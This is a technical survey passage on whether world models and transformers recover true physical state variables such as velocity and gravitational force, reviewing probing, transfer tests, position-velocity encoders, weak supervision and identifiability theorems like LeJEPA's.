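In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune copies of a trained model on small sets of new examples whose labels are functions of the true state. If the model organises its inputs by state, each copy should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state, and copies should often give different answers for inputs with different states. They point out that a probe cannot test this, because several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same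 latent variables, and the probe does not show which one the model uses.

They applied the test to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, its force predictions were poor.

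They also used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law behind the predicted forces. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19·m1)), and none was Newton's law. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

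The odd formulas are weaker evidence than the inaccurate forces, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple one fits. Missing information may also explain part of the failure. A light planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its own orbit, so the positions contain information about it only through the sun's slight motion. The transformer received positions rounded to about 0.014 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the sun), and even Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005 AU. The comparison model received the masses directly. But unknown masses would not explain why three of the five formulas do not contain the distance.

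A second experiment used models trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. Their top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Errors that leave the legal moves unchanged lie along an insensitive direction for the original task.

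### The reply on planetary orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with the orbits partly to how the transformer received positions. It sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate list of numbers for each bin. The lists started out random, so neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered a coordinate from the lists with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit fell into four fuzzy clusters. Computing a force that depends on distance requires more accurate positions. However, a linear probe of the first layer may underestimate how accurately the model represented positions, since later layers can combine the lists nonlinearly.

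Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, using a single planet and a fixed sun. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the models learned to cope with their own errors. The most important change was to the number of past positions the model received. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + Δt²·a(t)

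where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that receives only the last two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force. A model that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve.

The probe results matched this reasoning. When the models received two past positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Using fewer past positions made the force easier to recover but the orbit predictions less accurate, so good prediction did not require a precise internal representation of the force.

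These results show whether the force can be read out of a model, but they do not establish that the model uses the force to make its predictions, because the force in this simplified data depends only on the planet's current position, which every model receives. Liu and colleagues also note that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. Applying the transfer test to the two-position model would show whether it can use the force on a new problem.

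### Diagnosing the variable

Together, the test results give a diagnosis. The last column describes what the model predicts or does when only the speed changes.

| Diagnosis | Return after replacing z2 | New network trained with labels | Probe of z2 on new episodes | Response to a change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | Hardly changes | Recovers speed | Low | Little or none |
| Not in the input | May fall or stay the same | Fails | Low | None |
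| Present but unused | Hardly changes | Recovers speed | High | None or wrong |
| Mixed with other quantities | Falls | Recovers speed | Low for z2, high for all variables together | Often right |
| Grounded and used | Falls | Recovers speed | High | Right |

For Penkov and Ramamoorthy's velocities, the missing result is for a new network trained with labels. The drag variable in PokeWorld was present but unused after Tan and colleagues added targets from which drag was easy to read.

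A variable that is present but unused may be accurate enough for a dashboard today, but if the system continues to learn, nothing in the main objective keeps it accurate. The diagnosis also applies only to the task and range of states tested, so a new controller that drives the cart faster requires a new test.

### Building velocity from positions

If the images contain the speed but training did not extract it, one option is to compute it by a fixed rule instead of learning it. *PVEs* (Jonschkowski, Hafner and colleagues, 2017) introduced position-velocity encoders, which turn each image into a few position variables and define velocity as the difference between two successive positions, times a constant. The training loss encodes general assumptions about moving objects, for example that positions vary over time but change slowly, and that velocities also change slowly. Training uses no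 labels, rewards or image reconstruction.

To evaluate the encoders, they trained another network to predict the true quantities from the learned variables. The table shows the mean squared errors for the cart-pole, on a scale where guessing the mean gives an error of about 1.

| Quantity | Camera follows the cart | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.0007 | 0.0015 |
| Cart velocity | 0.0069 | 0.0198 |
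| Pole angle (sine) | 0.0012 | 0.0033 |
| Pole angular velocity | 0.0110 | 0.0264 |

The velocity errors are about 8 to 13 times as large as the position errors, because subtracting two positions combines their noise. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation e, the velocity error has standard deviation √2·e/Δt. With an error of 1 centimetre and 50 images per second, this is 0.71 metres per second, far more than the 0.2 metres per second that one push gives the cart. Comparing images a tenth of a second apart reduces it to 0.14 metres per second, but gives the average velocity over that interval instead of the current velocity.

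Even the largest error in the table leaves less than 3% of the variance unexplained. The method did worse on a task where a robot swings a ball into a cup. Its errors for the cup's velocity were about 0.65, probably because the cup moves in fast jerks, which violates the assumption of slow change.

Jaques, Burke and Hospedales (2020), in *NewtonianVAE*, also compute velocity as a difference of positions, but add a rule for how it changes:

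v(t+1) = v(t) + Δt·(A·x(t) + B·v(t) + C·u(t))

Here x is the position, u is the action, and A, B and C are diagonal matrices that a network computes. Because they are diagonal, each action affects only its own coordinate, which discourages mixing between coordinates. The entries of C must be positive, so a positive push increases velocity. This rules out the mirror-image solution that was possible with the frictionless cart, in which left and right are swapped throughout.

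Jaques and colleagues tested the model's latent variables with the simplest possible controller, which pushes in proportion to the difference between the goal and the current position. The controller reached its goals in all three simulated tasks. It failed with variables from an earlier world model called E2C, even though the plotted positions looked well organised. It also failed when they removed the restrictions on A, B and C from their own model.

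The method assumes that the system follows Newton's laws and that pushing towards a goal moves the system there. A cart-pole does not fit these assumptions because one motor moves both the cart and the pole, and the cart often has to move away from its goal first to tilt the pole the right way.

### Adding approximate labels or sensors

Training with labels requires fewer assumptions about the physics, and the labels need not be exact. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) assume only that the true value lies in an interval around the average of several noisy estimates, such as readings from GPS or radar. The width of the interval is a fraction δ of the variable's full range. For a cart on a 4.8-metre track and δ = 0.1, the interval is 0.48 metres wide, so the average can be off by up to 0.24 metres. Training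 pulls the latent variable towards this average. The engineer also supplies the form of the equations of motion, but not constants such as mass and friction.

Random errors in the labels largely cancel over many examples, but a bias that all the labels share does not. The equations of motion can correct some biases, such as speed labels that are always 20% too high, because those speeds conflict with the changes in position. The equations cannot correct a constant error in the cart's position, because the cart moves the same way everywhere on the track.

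Mao and colleagues report accurate long-range predictions for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a small self-driving car called Donkey Car. The noise in the labels was artificial, so the results do not show how well the method handles real sensor errors. The method also assumes that a sequence of images is enough to determine the quantity, so it cannot help when the images lack the necessary information.

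State-alignment losses use sensor readings more directly. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, compress the output of a large pretrained image network and train part of the compressed code to match the robot's joint and gripper readings. The loss rewards matching each code to the reading from the same moment over readings from other moments. The model must also predict the next reading.

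The aligned part of the code provably recovers the physical state up to an affine map, which is a linear transformation plus an offset. The proof assumes that different latent states produce different observations and different futures, that the model matches the true distribution of neighbouring observations, and that training has brought the alignment loss close enough to its minimum. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which an engineer can check only on the available data. An affine map can still mix variables, so a single latent variable need not correspond to a single joint angle.

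This approach requires recordings with sensor readings, which robots usually provide for their own joints but not for the objects they handle. The encoder also receives these readings as input, so a high probe score may mean only that the latent code retains them, not that the model can infer the state from images.

### Training on more varied targets

Adding prediction targets or tasks needs no direct labels for the variable, but the targets have to depend on it in different ways. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with query ambiguity, which for a given set of targets is the largest possible difference between two states whose targets agree to within a tolerance r. If the only target is a cart's current position, two carts with the same position can have any two speeds. If the targets are the positions now and one step later, each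 agreeing to within 1 centimetre, the speeds can differ by at most 2 centimetres per step. If the two positions are ten steps apart, with no pushes in between, the limit falls to 0.2 centimetres per step.

If a model's largest prediction error is L, the error in recovering the full state is provably at most the largest distance between two states whose targets differ by no more than 2L. Perfect prediction therefore guarantees recovery only if the targets distinguish all the states.

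They also prove that if a fixed set of m targets has to work for every possible encoder, the worst-case remaining error shrinks like m^(−1/(2d)), where d is roughly the number of independent quantities in the state. Halving this error takes 16 times as many targets when d is 2 and 256 times as many when d is 4. Choosing targets for a particular encoder can take far fewer. In the family of states they use for the proof, one suitable target is enough.

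This favours choosing targets that expose a known weakness over adding many similar ones. A task that makes the cart stop at different places from different speeds would provide more information about velocity than ten tasks that all keep it near the middle. Rich reference signals that satisfy persistent excitation serve a similar purpose for adaptive controllers.

### What the LeJEPA theorem assumes

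Under some conditions, a model can recover the variables with no labels or special tasks. LeJEPA is the training method on which LeWM builds. It makes the codes of related observations similar and uses SIGReg to give the codes a Gaussian distribution. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this recovers all the world's variables up to a rotation or reflection if:

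- the variables are independent and Gaussian, and remain so over time;
- each changes independently of the others, by z(t+1) = ρ·z(t) + √(1−ρ²)·noise, with the same ρ between 0 and 1 for all of them;
- the code has exactly as many dimensions as there are variables;
- training reaches the best possible loss.

The proof splits each learned variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one observation to the next, these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, the first three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training rewards codes that stay similar from one observation to the next, so any nonlinear part makes the loss worse. The paper also proves that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee.

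The second condition excludes a moving cart, because its next position depends on its current velocity.

How the data are collected also affects how well a latent variable tracks the real quantity. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of the two-jointed Reacher arm. When the joint angles followed the theorem's assumptions, the R² reached 0.95. With neighbouring images from a controller pursuing goals, it was 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other. Using images eight steps apart raised these values to 0.80 and 0.78. The controller's data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with movements that resemble a random walk.

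The remaining rotation is harmless for a planner whose objective depends only on distances between states, but it makes a dashboard reading of z2 meaningless. In *DSReg*, Zheng and colleagues remove this rotation after training by rotating the latent variables so that the observations depend on as few of them as possible. Their proof assumes that each variable affects a different set of observed quantities and that the effects of two variables on an observed quantity are never exactly proportional.

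Position and velocity in a pair of images violate this assumption. If the cart is now at p and moves by v per step, the earlier image shows it at p − v. Increasing v therefore has the opposite effect on every pixel of that image to increasing p. One can describe the images by p and v, or by p − v and a second variable that completes the state. Either way, one image depends on one variable and the other on two, so counting dependencies does not determine which description is right.

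### When a missing quantity is a fault

Some quantities missing from a latent state do not need to be restored. Pretrained image networks encode textures, lighting and background, and Fu and colleagues argue that a world model wastes capacity by predicting all of it. For example, a robot crossing a room needs to know where the furniture is but not what colour the walls are. On Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, their compressed model succeeded more often than models that predicted the full output of such a network.

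Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* that a penalty favouring fewer connections between tasks and latent variables can separate what the tasks need from what they do not. This separation does not require recovering every variable individually, so it can rely on weaker assumptions. They still assume that each observation determines the full state, but a still image of a moving cart does not determine the cart's velocity.

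The experiments with orbits also support this view, since the models that encoded the ellipse made better predictions than those that encoded the force more precisely. When a system will only do the task it learned, and tests cover the conditions it will meet, a wrong velocity variable is acceptable if it makes the system simpler or more accurate.

A mismatch between a latent variable and the real quantity becomes a fault when someone reuses the variable for another task. In the Othello experiments, models whose answers followed the state of the board more closely were also better at learning to answer new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces. A model that represents only enough of the board to find legal moves has to learn the rest from the new examples.

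Monitoring puts a latent variable to a new use even if the controller's task stays the same. Mao and colleagues envision a safety monitor that checks predicted positions and speeds and intervenes before a car enters an occupied lane. If the speed variable is wrong, the monitor can miss a dangerous approach while the controller's average return remains high. The engineer should therefore test the variable close to the danger limit, where training data are often scarce.

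A latent variable can explain the controller's action only if it is accurate and the controller uses it. Suppose we say that the controller pushed the cart right because the pole was falling fast to the right. This is true only if the controller would have acted differently had the pole been falling more slowly. If the speed variable is accurate but the controller ignores it, the explanation would be convincing but wrong.
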